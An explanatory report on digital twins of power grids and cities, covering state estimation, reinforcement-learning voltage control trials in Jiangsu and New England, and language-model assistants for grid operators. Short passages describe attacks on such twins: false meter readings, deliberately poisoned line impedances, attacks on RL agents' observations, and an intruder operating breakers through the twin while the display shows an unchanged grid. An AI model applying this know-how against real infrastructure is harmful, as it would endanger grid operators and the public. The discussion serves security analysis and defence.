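# Digital Twins of Power Grids and Cities: AI Control and Security

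## What a digital twin of a grid or city contains and how AI uses it

A digital twin is a computer model that uses live data to match a real system and can influence that system in return, directly or through people. The system may be a wind turbine, a factory, a power grid or a whole city. Grid operators and city governments use twins to monitor conditions in thousands of places at once, to work out what would happen if a power line failed or a road closed, and increasingly to choose what to do next. AI affects the real system most directly in this last use.

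The idea of a digital twin is older than the term. In *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*, Liu and David (2026) trace it to the simulators that NASA fed with spacecraft data during the Apollo programme. They credit a 2010 NASA roadmap with the definition that later writers built on.

### Model, shadow and twin

Vendors and researchers use the term "digital twin" loosely. The usual classification comes from *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues, 2018), which sorts systems by the direction in which data flow automatically. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pfeiffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the categories with a car. A design drawing on a computer is a digital model because data pass between the drawing and the car only when somebody enters them by hand. The speed and mileage on the dashboard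 are a digital shadow because the car updates them automatically, but editing them would not affect the car. In a digital twin, data flow automatically in both directions, so a change to the digital object also changes the real one.

By this test, many systems that vendors sell as twins are shadows. Kritzinger and colleagues reviewed the manufacturing literature and found little on true twins and more on models and shadows. Zomerdijk, Palensky and colleagues (2024) make the same complaint about power systems in *On future power system digital twins*. According to *From Digital Twins to Digital Twin Prototypes* (2024), the platforms for building twins from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and the open-source Eclipse project also deliver a shadow, and customers who want the return path have to program it. Researchers also disagree about whether ISO 23247, the international standard for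 twins in manufacturing, describes a twin or a shadow. *From Digital Twins to Digital Twin Prototypes* classes it as a shadow, while Pfeiffer and colleagues point to a layer in it that controls devices.

*Systems of Twinned Systems* (2025) reviewed 80 studies of linked twins and classed 66 as fully autonomous and 6 as shadows. This count seems to contradict the points above, but it is weak evidence about what runs in grid control rooms, because the studies come from many fields and the paper's category of full autonomy includes independent monitoring as well as control.

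Sources also disagree over whether the definition of a digital twin should include automatic control. Liu and David require the ability to control the system. *Missing Dimensions* (2026) rejects that requirement and instead asks for a two-way data link, synchronisation, a faithful representation and the means to reason about the real system. Where people live inside the system, it says the twin should offer options and let them choose. The broader definition is more useful for security, because an operator who trusts a bad recommendation opens the same circuit breaker that a program would have opened. A system that proposes specific actions therefore counts as a twin even when a person carries them out, while one that only displays conditions is a digital shadow.

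### Inside a grid twin

A grid twin starts with slowly changing records of every line, cable and transformer: its electrical parameters, the load it can carry and its location. The twin then adds the topology, meaning which lines and switches are connected at a given moment. *JuliaGrid* (Cosovic, Kundacina and colleagues, 2025) explains that software called a topology processor builds the topology from the reported positions of circuit breakers. The result is a map of buses (the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet) and the branches between them. If one breaker reports the wrong position, every later calculation uses an incorrect map of the grid.

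Live readings come from SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) and phasor measurement units. SCADA collects voltage levels, currents and power flows from remote equipment and sends commands to it. Phasor measurement units sample much faster and also measure the timing of the alternating-current wave against a common clock. Measuring this timing directly is valuable because the difference in timing between the two ends of a high-voltage line largely determines how much power flows along it.

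Readings are noisy, and some never arrive. State estimation uses them to calculate the most likely condition of the whole grid. The software first checks whether it has enough readings to fix a unique answer, and fills any gaps with pseudo-measurements, which are plausible values such as a typical load for that hour. It then searches for the voltages that best fit all the readings, and calculates each reading's residual, which is the difference between the reading and the value the fitted model implies. If a residual is suspiciously large, the software discards that reading and runs the fit again. This works because engineers install more meters than the minimum, so readings overlap, but carefully matched false readings can still pass the check.

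Operators can then ask what-if questions. Power-flow simulation computes the voltages and flows for a given pattern of generation and demand. Contingency analysis repeats the calculation with one component removed at a time, to check whether the grid would survive the loss of any single line, transformer or generator (an N-1 contingency). With demand and weather forecasts, operators can run the same calculations for the coming hours and days.

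Transmission operators had most of what a digital twin contains before anyone used the term. It is in the energy management system (EMS), the control-room software that models a transmission grid and helps operators run it. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, defines the main EMS functions in *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021). One is automatic generation control, which adjusts the output of power plants as the grid's frequency drifts. Software was therefore adjusting generators without a person's approval long before control rooms used machine learning. AI changes how the software makes decisions and how many kinds of decisions operators delegate to it.

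Distribution grids, the lower-voltage networks that serve streets and homes, have far fewer instruments. Twins of these grids rely on data from smart meters, and on assumptions for the parts without meters.

### Inside a city twin

Most people picture a city twin's 3D map when they think of the twin. *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025) describes how surveyors build this map from laser scans (LiDAR), overlapping aerial photographs and drone flights. Layers on top of the map show the city's networks, including streets with their lanes and signals, and utilities such as power cables, water mains and gas pipes.

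In *AI-Powered CPS-Enabled Vulnerable-User-Aware Urban Transportation Digital Twin*, Fu, Turkcan and colleagues (2025) compare traffic sensors and find that each kind has weaknesses. Roadside cameras can tell a cyclist from a pedestrian but work poorly in bad weather. Radar measures speed well but identifies few types of road user. Satellite positions from phones can be off by a few metres, which may be too imprecise for a collision warning. Software turns the sensor data into counts and tracks, and a simulator projects where the traffic is heading. Fu and colleagues' definition also requires the twin to send a control policy or a warning back to the street. They add that a badly calibrated simulator can produce harmful traffic measures.

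Other simulations estimate how much heat and power buildings will need, or how air pollution spreads. *A Digital Urban Twin Enabling Interactive Pollution Predictions and Enhanced Planning* (2025) describes a pollution simulation that updates automatically with data from measuring stations. Planners can add trees and buildings by hand to see how the pollutants would move. By the data-flow test, this is a digital shadow combined with a manually edited model, which is probably all a planner needs.

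A city twin usually consists of several programs. *The Urban Model Platform* (2025) proposes a shared backbone to which different bodies connect their own simulation models, partly so that no single entity controls the whole. *Urban Metaverse* (2025) calls a similar arrangement a "twin of twins". City twins also lack a physical check that grid twins have. The power entering a grid bus must equal the power leaving it, so a wrong meter reading is inconsistent with the readings around it. Traffic counts along a road don't have to balance, because cars park or turn off into side streets, so a false count is hard to distinguish from unusual traffic.

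### One reading on its way to a decision

A digital twin of the grid on the Danish island of Bornholm shows how meter readings can lead to a proposed action. The island has about 40,000 inhabitants, a peak demand of roughly 55 megawatts and a subsea cable to Sweden. *Digital Twin for Real-Time Security Assessment and Flexibility Activation* (Sundhu, Kahraman and Chatzivasileiadis, 2026) models the island's 60-kilovolt network, which has 16 main substations, and tests the twin on a year of measurements.

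Smart meters supply the figure for how much power a feeder, a 10-kilovolt line serving part of the island, drew in the last 15 minutes. A data platform at the Technical University of Denmark passes this figure to the twin, which adds it to those from the other feeders at the same substation. The resulting total does not show how much each feeder drew.

The meters provide readings of active power, which does useful work, but not of reactive power, which swings back and forth between source and load and strongly affects voltage. Sundhu and colleagues estimate reactive power by assuming a fixed power factor (the ratio of active power to the total power the wires must carry) of 0.95 for loads and 0.99 for generation. Their model therefore assigns every 10-megawatt load about 3.3 megavars of reactive power, though the correct figure would be 4.8 if the load's true power factor were 0.90.

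A power-flow calculation turns these totals into a voltage at every bus and a loading for every line and transformer. The twin compares the voltages with a permitted band of 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal value, and the loadings with 90 per cent of rated capacity. It then removes 23 lines and 16 transformers, one at a time, and repeats the comparison. If anything falls outside the limits, an optimiser looks for new generator settings that bring the grid back within bounds with as little change as possible:

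$$\text{minimise} \quad w_P \sum_g (\Delta P_g)^2 + w_Q \sum_g (\Delta Q_g)^2$$

Here $\Delta P_g$ and $\Delta Q_g$ are the changes that the optimiser makes to the active and reactive power of generator $g$. The weights $w_P$ and $w_Q$ penalise these changes, with the larger penalty on active power. The computation takes less than 140 seconds, well within the 15 minutes between readings.

No lines or transformers were overloaded in the tests, but voltage was sometimes too high. With demand 20 per cent below the base case, 1.69 per cent of operating points exceeded the upper voltage limit. In the N-1 tests, the share was 1.42 per cent, with peaks of 1.08 times the nominal value. In the model, the new settings eliminated all these violations.

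Whether they would do so on the island is less certain. The simulated grid broke its voltage limit, and voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which nobody measured. The optimiser also lets a generator run at up to 85 per cent of its historical maximum regardless of the current wind or sun, so it could accept a setting that a wind farm cannot deliver. Finally, the readings go straight into the power-flow calculation, which treats them as correct, so a false meter total would affect the proposed settings without producing a residual that could expose it.

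Sundhu and colleagues do not describe those settings being sent to the generators automatically, so Bornholm's system is a digital shadow under the strict typology. It still counts as a twin in the broader sense because it produces specific settings for someone to apply.

### Three uses for AI

On Bornholm, a conventional solver picks the settings, and no part of the process learns from experience. AI could be used at almost any stage. *Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys uses ranging from faster physics calculations through fault detection to language-model agents that manage the whole system. For control, the most important method here is reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward.

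The program being trained is called the agent. At each step it receives an observation, such as the voltages at a hundred buses, and responds with an action, such as a new setting for one generator. The simulated grid then moves to its next condition and returns a reward, a number calculated by a formula the designers fix in advance. The formula might give one point when every voltage is within the allowed band and subtract a penalty for each one that is not. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and it is often a neural network. Over a great many attempts, training adjusts the policy towards actions that increase the total reward, not just the immediate one, since an action that helps now may cause trouble ten minutes later. The reward covers only what the designers include, so if they omit equipment wear, a policy that operates switches too often scores as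 well as one that uses them sparingly.

Early in training, an agent acts almost at random, which no operator would allow on a live grid, but it can practise on a twin. *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems* (2026) makes this point about laboratory equipment, where developers can use a twin to train and refine models without endangering the system or its operators. However, the agent learns the twin's errors along with its physics. An agent trained on the Bornholm twin, for example, would have practised on a grid with a constant power factor.

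A twin can also supply recommendations while the real grid runs. Liu and David give the example of voltage control. When demand peaks or renewable output shifts, the twin simulates possible corrections, such as drawing reactive power from local generators or changing the network's layout. Operators use the results to pick the most effective correction. An RL agent can reduce the number of options by proposing which corrections to simulate.

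The remaining use of a twin is to test changes before they reach the real grid. When a person or program proposes opening a line, the twin simulates the result, and the action goes ahead only if the simulated grid stays within its limits. Zomerdijk and colleagues envisage a slower version for software, in which grid operators copy a control module into the twin, validate it there and then install it back in the control centre. Both kinds of test need a twin that cannot affect the real equipment. Pfeiffer and colleagues distinguish offline models, which are safe for experiments, from online ones, where a change can reach the real system. Using one twin for both training and testing is risky because if its model of a transformer is wrong, the agent will learn the error and the test will not detect it.

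### Who acts

Some digital twins are allowed to run in a closed loop, where the software's decisions take effect without a person approving each one. Liu and David divide the rest into two types, using a distinction from earlier work by David and Bork. A human-supervised twin has the technical means to control the system, but a person must approve its actions. A human-actuated twin has no automatic way to move the equipment and relies on people to do it, for instance by issuing them work orders.

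The distinction matters for security because a human-supervised twin already has a working connection to the equipment, and only a rule or software setting stops it from acting without approval. An intruder who gets past the approval step controls real breakers. With a human-actuated twin, the intruder still has to deceive a person, but that person offers less protection if they can judge a proposal only from the display of the twin that made it.

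It is unclear how far grids will move towards closed loops. Liu and David think trust is the main thing that must improve before supervised twins become fully automatic. Zomerdijk and colleagues expect the twin to support the control centre rather than replace it, but they report that some grid operators want it to be the centre's core. Su and colleagues treat autonomous management by AI agents as the last stage of a twin's development.

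### Four places where things can go wrong

The data feed brings in readings, the model interprets them, a display shows people the result, and a command path carries decisions to the equipment. Each of these four parts can fail by accident or through an attack. *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (Voas, Mell and colleagues, 2025), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST IR 8356), lists five features of twins that need special attention to security, and these correspond fairly well to the four parts.

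| Place | What can go wrong | Features in the NIST report |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Readings are false, late or missing | Massive instrumentation of objects |
| Model | Parameters, topology or assumptions differ from the real system, or somebody alters or steals the model | Centralisation of measurements; common standards for twin definitions |
| Display | People see a condition that is not the real one | Visualisation of the object's operation |
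| Command path | A false command gets through, or a correct one does not | Remote control; common standards for twin definitions |

The sensors are a security concern because they are cheap, numerous and networked, and many have little computing power to spare for protection. Voas and colleagues note that their number also helps the defender, since an attacker would have to take over many scattered devices to see or control the whole object. A twin removes that advantage by gathering all the readings in one place. Anyone who breaks into a grid's twin gets all of its data, including a map of where the grid is weakest.

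Common standards appear twice in the table because they apply to both the model and the controls. In the NIST report, a twin definition is a machine-readable description of a type of object, which many twins can share. Sharing lets one supplier's transformer model work in another supplier's twin, but a corrupted definition can cause errors in every twin that uses it.

The model can fail without an attack. Voas and colleagues observe that a digital copy doesn't reflect cracked metal or run-down batteries until somebody updates it. The software also sometimes stops working. Grid companies reported 88 losses of energy management system functions to NERC in 2018, 74 in 2019 and 58 in 2020, though part of that fall probably reflects a change in the reporting rules. Nearly half were failures of state estimation or contingency analysis. The median failure lasted about an hour, and none led to a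 loss of generation, lines or supply to customers.

That record is reassuring mainly about twins that stop working. Operators who lose their state estimator usually know it, and can telephone neighbouring control rooms or run the grid more cautiously. If the twin shows a plausible but false picture, they have no reason to do either. In the worst case that Voas and colleagues describe, an attacker operates the equipment through the twin's own controls, which are easier to understand than the raw signals underneath, while the screen keeps showing the operator an unchanged system.

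## A voltage controller trained by reinforcement learning: Jiangsu and New England

In November 2019, engineers installed a reinforcement-learning agent in the control centre of the Jiangsu Electric Power Company, part of the State Grid Corporation of China. The agent computed voltage settings for the power plants around one city. Di Shi, one of its developers, later worked with ISO New England, which operates the New England grid, to test similar agents on a model of that grid. An agent learns the errors of the digital twin it trains on, and they tried to measure how much error it can tolerate. The Jiangsu project is better evidence of how close such agents have come to running a real grid.

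### Why voltage has to stay in a band

Engineers express voltage "per unit", as a fraction of the equipment's design value. On a 220-kilovolt line, 0.95 per unit is 209 kilovolts and 1.05 is 231. Voltage that is too high damages insulation. When voltage is too low, lines have to carry more current to deliver the same power, which increases losses and lowers the voltage further, in the worst case until it collapses.

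The drop in voltage along a line is roughly

$$\Delta V \approx \frac{RP + XQ}{V}$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the active and reactive power flowing through it, and $R$ and $X$ are its resistance and reactance, the two parts of its impedance. On high-voltage lines $X$ is much larger than $R$, so the cheapest way to move the voltage is to supply or absorb reactive power close to where the problem is. Shi and Wang (2019), in *Grid Mind*, list the usual means. Operators can change the voltage set point of a generator, switch shunt devices (capacitors supply reactive power and reactors absorb it), or adjust the tap ratio of a transformer.

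Much of this is already automated. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes the three-level systems used in France, Italy and China. Regulators at the generators respond within seconds, zone controllers correct voltages at selected buses within minutes, and a central optimiser resets the targets every 15 minutes to several hours. The central level requires an accurate model of the whole grid, including how strongly each device affects each voltage, which changes when load shifts or a line trips. An RL agent learns most of this during training and then responds almost immediately.

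### The control problem

*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a system called Grid Mind and sets up the problem on a standard test grid with 14 buses and 5 generators. The state (what the agent observes) consists of the voltage and phase angle at each bus and the active and reactive power on each line and transformer. An action assigns each of the five generators a set point of 0.95, 0.975, 1.0, 1.025 or 1.05 per unit.

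That gives 3,125 possible actions. In one experiment Shi and Wang kept only the 120 in which every generator has a different value, which rules out the obvious choice of running them all at 1.0. Elsewhere they report that agents did worse as the number of possible actions grew.

After each action, a power-flow program recomputes the voltages and the agent receives a reward. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, give a general form with three bands:

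$$
r = \begin{cases}
+R_p & \text{if every bus is between 0.95 and 1.05} \\
-R_n & \text{if some bus is outside that band, but all are between 0.8 and 1.2} \\
-R_{\text{penalty}} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The large penalty also applies when the power-flow calculation diverges, meaning it finds no voltages that satisfy the equations. Grid Mind used the same bands, except that its middle one extended to 1.25. Designers can add further terms to the reward, for instance to discourage losses.

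An episode starts from one operating condition and ends when no violation remains, the calculation diverges, or the agent runs out of attempts. The episode's score is the average of its rewards, so fixing a problem in one move scores higher than fixing it in three.

All the attempts in an episode apply to the same moment, with the same demand, so the agent can't learn that a setting may cause trouble ten minutes later. The basic reward also leaves out equipment wear.

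### One control step for a bus at 0.94

Suppose one bus is at 0.94 per unit and all the others are within the band. For illustration, let $R_p$ be 100 and $R_n$ be 50. The agent raises the set point of the nearest generator from 1.000 to 1.025. If the bus's voltage changes by 0.6 times the change at the generator, it rises by 0.015 to 0.955. The power-flow program finds every bus within the band, so the agent receives 100 points and the episode ends with a score of 100.

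A less experienced agent might adjust a distant generator that has only a third of the effect. The bus then reaches 0.945, and the agent loses 50 points. A second action on the nearer generator brings the bus to 0.960 and earns 100 points, so the average over the two actions is 25. Grid Mind's training followed this pattern. In episode 8 the agent needed two actions to clear the violations, while in episode 5,000 it corrected low or high voltages at six buses with one action.

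### How soft actor-critic learns

Grid Mind's first agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each action on a fixed list will bring. The Jiangsu agent used a newer method, soft actor-critic (SAC), which can output any set point within a range. SAC trains an "actor", which is the policy, alongside two "critics", which estimate the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The actor gives a spread of probabilities over possible settings, and training adjusts it to maximise

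$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^t\left(r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right)\right]$$

Here $\gamma$, which was 0.99 in Jiangsu, makes later rewards count slightly less. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how widely the policy $\pi$ spreads its choices, and $\alpha$ sets how much that spread counts. The entropy bonus keeps the agent trying alternatives after it has found one setting that works.

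The software stores every attempt in a memory and draws random samples from it. For each sample, it moves both critics towards the target

$$y = r_t + \gamma\left(\min_{i=1,2} Q_i(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_{t+1}))\right)$$

and then shifts the actor towards actions that the critics rate highly. Using the lower of the two estimates guards against a critic that overrates actions it has rarely met. In the example above, the good first move ends the episode, so its target is simply 100. The poor one has a target of about 49 if entropy is left out, because it earns −50 and leads to a state worth 0.99 × 100. The actor therefore learns to go to the nearer generator first.

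### The Jiangsu prototype

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) explains that the developers trained their agent on the control centre's own energy management system (EMS). Every five minutes the EMS saved a snapshot of the grid, and the power-flow program that operators already used calculated the effect of each action the agent tried. The test area was the city of Zhangjiagang, with 45 substations, about 100 transmission lines and 12 generators in 5 power plants. For each snapshot, the agent produced one voltage set point per plant in under 20 milliseconds.

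The agent's targets differed from Grid Mind's. It had to keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.07, so the bus voltage that rose to 0.955 in the example would still have been too low. It also had to cut transmission losses by at least 0.5 per cent without overloading any line.

The reward formula sets the penalty for a voltage violation as the product of the distances to the two limits, divided by 100. Diao and colleagues do not give the unit. For a single 220-kilovolt bus at 0.94 per unit, the penalty is about 1.9 points if the formula uses kilovolts and almost nothing if it uses per-unit values. A setting that clears every violation but raises losses by 2 per cent receives a penalty of 100. Read literally, the formula therefore gives the agent a higher score for leaving the bus low than for choosing that setting. This may not have mattered much, since raising a low voltage usually reduces losses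 as well, but lowering a high voltage can increase them.

Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020 the team collected 7,249 snapshots. Diao and colleagues report valid controls for 99.41 per cent of them and an average cut in losses of 3.64 per cent. Of the 1,019 snapshots with voltage violations, the agent's settings cleared all violations in 1,014 and reduced them in the other five. For roughly the first 150 snapshots, the agent had difficulty finding settings that worked.

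These figures are weaker evidence of how the controller would perform in new conditions than they seem. The team added two copies of the data, shuffled the combined set, and used 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. Most test snapshots would therefore have had an exact copy in the training set, and even without the copying, two snapshots taken five minutes apart are nearly the same. A test on a later month would have been more informative. The period is also long enough for about 12,000 snapshots at five-minute intervals, and the paper does not explain what happened to the rest.

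### Whether the settings reached the generators

The agent appears not to have controlled power plants, although it was described as "deployed". A diagram in *Learning to Operate Distribution Grids with Extreme Penetration of Renewables* (Shi, 2023) shows that the EMS passed a snapshot to the agent, whose settings went into a power-flow calculation for validation. The team then compared the result with that of the existing automatic voltage control. The diagram shows no path from the agent to a generator.

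Diao and colleagues also describe a separate closed-loop pilot, still under way at the time, in which an agent would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone. In the 2019 design for Grid Mind, human operators were to verify each suggestion before anyone acted on it. Neither Diao and colleagues nor Shi reports an operator in Jiangsu verifying suggestions. The prototype was most likely running in parallel with the real controls, computing what it would have done.

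The savings are therefore calculated values. Shi estimates them at several million dollars a year, based on a week in late November 2019 when losses fell by an average of 3.87 per cent during the execution period. The published loss reductions are relative to the grid before the agent acted, so they do not show whether a conventional optimiser working on the same snapshot would have saved as much.

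The power-flow check used the same kind of model as the training, so it could not have exposed a wrong line reactance in the EMS.

Little is known about the prototype's later use. Shi's 2023 slides still gave the November 2019 results and none from the closed-loop pilot. The 2025 SAC paper, which Diao co-wrote, covers a provincial control centre in East China and uses around 9,000 snapshots, about 6,000 of them for training. The agent cleared all the voltage violations in the test set but cut losses by only about 1 per cent. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* counts this as a gain on top of the automatic control already running when the snapshots were taken. Since the grid was much larger than Zhangjiagang's, 1 per cent may be the better guide to what a province could save.

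The same paper reports tests of a second agent, which adjusts the output of 150 generators to keep five transmission corridors below 90 per cent of their limits. The agent succeeded within three attempts and changed generation by at most 5 per cent. These tests also used recorded snapshots and the control centre's simulation software.

### Reinforcement learning on live grids in 2025 and 2026

At least one RL agent has reportedly sent commands to a working grid. According to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), when solar output surged in Xinchang County on 12 June 2026, an agent issued commands to halt hydropower units and changed the operating mode of two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines, which stopped power from flowing backwards through the network. These interventions are more drastic than a small change in a voltage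 set point.

Xinhua is a state news agency reporting on a state company. It doesn't mention whether a dispatcher approved the commands or how often the agent has proposed something wrong, which is what an engineer would most want to know. It reports a 32 per cent rise in the local consumption rate of renewable energy during the pilot period, but that is a comparison with the previous year, and other things could have changed in between.

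Elsewhere, AI voltage control has reached real equipment through other methods, or through methods its developers do not specify. Chubu Electric Power Grid has used AI in Japan's Nagano region since May 2023. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control* (Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki, 2026) explains that the company took a year of grid data, computed the best settings for each condition and trained its models to reproduce them, without the trial and error used in reinforcement learning. The models assist the operators.

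Some of the Jiangsu developers had come to favour a similar approach by 2020. In *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined the choice of algorithm, state and reward in RL voltage control, and proposed imitation learning to solve the problems they had seen. Their agent learned effective actions directly and needed much less training time. It isn't obvious what trial and error adds when a conventional solver can already compute good answers offline.

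A team at Sandia National Laboratories first connected its AI controller to commercial inverters and a simulated grid, partly to test how late messages affected it. The team then tried the controller at two sites in Lubbock, Texas. Sandia's announcement, *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady*, compares one day with the controller to one day without it. Voltage at the site usually ran about 5 per cent high, and the controller brought it closer to the target. Two days are too few to separate the controller's effect from the weather's, and the announcement does not identify the learning method.

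Staff of the grid operators RTE (France), National Grid ESO (Britain) and 50Hertz (Germany) also helped develop *RL2Grid* (2025), a public test for RL that standardises a set of grid-control tasks and adds safety constraints based on the operators' experience. *RL2Grid* concludes that existing RL methods struggle with the uncertainty, long time horizons and hard physical limits of real grids.

### The New England tests

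ISO New England's engineers wanted to know whether an agent would still work if the grid model was inaccurate, a line had tripped, or the grid had changed since training. The operator partly funded the work, and five of its staff were co-authors.

Its production model has about 21,000 buses, 24,000 branches and 19,000 breakers. Shi and colleagues merged buses separated only by breakers and focused on about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches. They also used the 14-bus grid and a synthetic 200-bus model of part of Illinois.

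To test the effect of model error, the researchers trained agents under four conditions: correct line impedances, an 8 per cent error on one line, a 20 per cent error on one line, and random errors of up to 20 per cent in either direction on every line. They then tested all the agents on the correct model. Each run had 10,000 training episodes and 5,000 test episodes, and the researchers repeated the procedure five times with different random seeds.

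On the 200-bus grid, agents trained with the wrong impedances still scored close to the maximum, meaning they usually corrected the voltages in a single step. These agents used DDPG, an older algorithm related to SAC. When the reward also included losses, model errors made the agents somewhat less efficient. Shi and colleagues conclude that model inaccuracies do not significantly compromise the agents, and that this proves them suitable for real power grids.

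The outage tests used SAC and included the New England model. The team trained an agent on 20 selected outages of one or two components, then tested it on 10 new outages across 5,000 scenarios. The agent cleared the voltage violations in one step every time.

Another experiment on the 200-bus grid addressed equipment wear. An agent with no incentive to limit its actions adjusted all 17 tap-changing transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases. When the researchers added a bonus for each transformer left alone, the number of adjustments fell.

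### How much model error an agent can tolerate

The impedance result is believable. In the example of the bus at 0.94, the expected rise was 0.015. If the real effect is 20 per cent weaker, the bus rises by 0.012 to 0.952, which is still inside the band. If it had fallen short, the agent would have observed the remaining violation and acted again. Losses have no such margin, because any deviation from the best setting wastes some power. This fits the small loss of efficiency that Shi and colleagues found.

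The conclusion about real grids goes too far, though. The researchers varied the impedances only on the 14-bus and 200-bus grids, so they did not test the effect of model error on the New England model. The "real" grid in the test was also a simulation, and it differed from the training model only in the impedances they had changed. In a real control centre, the map may show a breaker in the wrong position, a generator may not follow its set point, or a meter may have drifted. None of these is an impedance error, and a wrong breaker position can change which generator affects which bus.

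Random errors are also easier for the agent to handle than deliberate ones, because they tend to cancel out. Suppose that power reaches a bus over nine similar lines in a row, with a total voltage drop of 0.05 per unit. If each line's impedance has an independent error, spread evenly between −20 and +20 per cent, the typical error on one line is 11.5 per cent. Over nine lines it averages out to 11.5/√9, or about 3.8 per cent, which shifts the computed voltage by about 0.002 per unit. An attacker who altered the model (poisoning) could set all nine errors to 20 per cent in the same direction. The computed voltage would then be off by 0.01 per unit, five times as much, although each error would still be within the range that the study tested.

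An agent's ability to try again also depends on accurate readings. In the impedance tests, the agents always observed the correct voltages after each action. False readings would remove that safeguard, and *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) notes that earlier research had found standard RL agents vulnerable to attacks on their observations. The Jiangsu design retrained on live snapshots twice a week, so false readings could also affect the policy it learned.

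The outage result applies more narrowly, because its 5,000 scenarios cover only ten outages. A grid with 3,400 branches has 3,400 possible single-branch outages and nearly 5.8 million possible pairs. In some scenarios the outage itself removed the violation before the agent acted. The study does not compare the agent with a conventional controller, so it does not show how hard the remaining scenarios were. The published curves for the 200-bus impedance tests average the reward over 50 episodes at a time, which can hide an occasional bad decision. Before letting an agent run in a closed loop, an operator would need to know how bad the worst of those decisions was.

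## AI assistants that recommend actions to grid operators

An agent like the one in Jiangsu returns a short list of voltage settings, but grid operators also read alarms, look up procedures, run studies and agree changes with other control rooms. Much of this work involves text, so several US organisations are building recommendation services on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. One of them is the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a Department of Energy laboratory called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) until 2025.

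Grid operators have a heavy workload. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) puts a flood of alarms at 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. According to *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), NERC's reliability standards alone run to 1,926 pages, and operators must also follow regional and company procedures. An assistant that found the right page and grouped related alarms would be useful even if it never proposed an action.

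### Three tools from one laboratory

Real-Time Analytics for Bulk Grid (RTAG) simulates control-room operations for the whole Western Interconnection, the synchronised grid of western North America. NREL's *Control Room of the Future* explains that RTAG connects a commercial training simulator, which imitates an energy management system (EMS), to software that tests whether the grid stays stable after a disturbance. Users can remove several components while the simulated day continues. They can also cut the simulated data links to a control room or power plant and see how this affects state estimation and automatic generation control.

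RTAG is a research simulator that can build study cases from real-time and historical EMS data. NREL describes no path from it back to real equipment, so it is closer to a digital shadow than a digital twin. The laboratory plans to develop a virtual operator assistant from RTAG, and NLR's *Transmission-Level Operations*, last updated in January 2026, still describes the assistant as future work.

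eGridGPT is the language-model assistant. It is meant to read an operator's question alongside live grid data, suggest actions, test them on a digital twin and display the results. Choi and colleagues start from open models such as Llama 3 and Mistral, which a utility can run on its own computers. They plan to train the assistant in three stages, on general power engineering, then on control-room standards, and finally on one utility's own procedures and records. Security rules are the main reason for keeping it on site, and Kroposki's slides state that those rules currently allow no cloud service.

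The SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool (SEA-IT) applies the same idea to alarms. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) shows the tool's dashboard and describes the tool as funded by the Department of Energy and running on an on-premises AI model. The slides don't mention any utility that uses it.

| Tool | Data it reads | What it produces | Where it runs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTAG | EMS data, forecasts of the generation mix, other simulators | Simulated grid conditions and study cases | At the laboratory | Working research simulator |
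| eGridGPT | Operator's question, SCADA readings, state estimation and contingency results | Answers and recommended actions | Designed for a utility's own computers | Proof of concept |
| SEA-IT | Alarm database, equipment locations, operating instructions | Explanations of alarms, with proposals to accept or refuse | On-premises | Prototype |

### From an alarm to a decision

Suppose a line with a limit of 400 megawatts is carrying 430 because a neighbouring line has tripped. (The numbers are illustrative, but the steps follow the workflow that Choi and colleagues set out.) The operator receives an alarm and asks eGridGPT for a remedy. The assistant combines the question with the latest data and drafts a proposal to cut plant A's output by 100 megawatts and raise plant B's by the same amount. The operator can't see this draft yet.

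The digital twin then simulates the change. If 45 per cent of a change in A's output shows up on the overloaded line, but only 5 per cent of a change in B's, the swap takes 40 megawatts off the line and leaves it at 390, which is within the limit. But the loss of one more line might push another 22 megawatts onto this one, bringing it to 412, so the proposal fails the N-1 test. A swap of 150 megawatts brings the line down to 370, or 392 after that loss, and passes.

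The operator sees the remaining option and can add a what-if, such as a failed communication link, which the twin also simulates. A final filter removes anything that could cause a major outage. The operator then decides whether to act. eGridGPT cannot carry out its own suggestions, so it is human-actuated in Liu and David's terms.

Choi and colleagues call the simulation step "reinforcement learning", but they describe a check on a finished proposal, with no reward from which the model learns.

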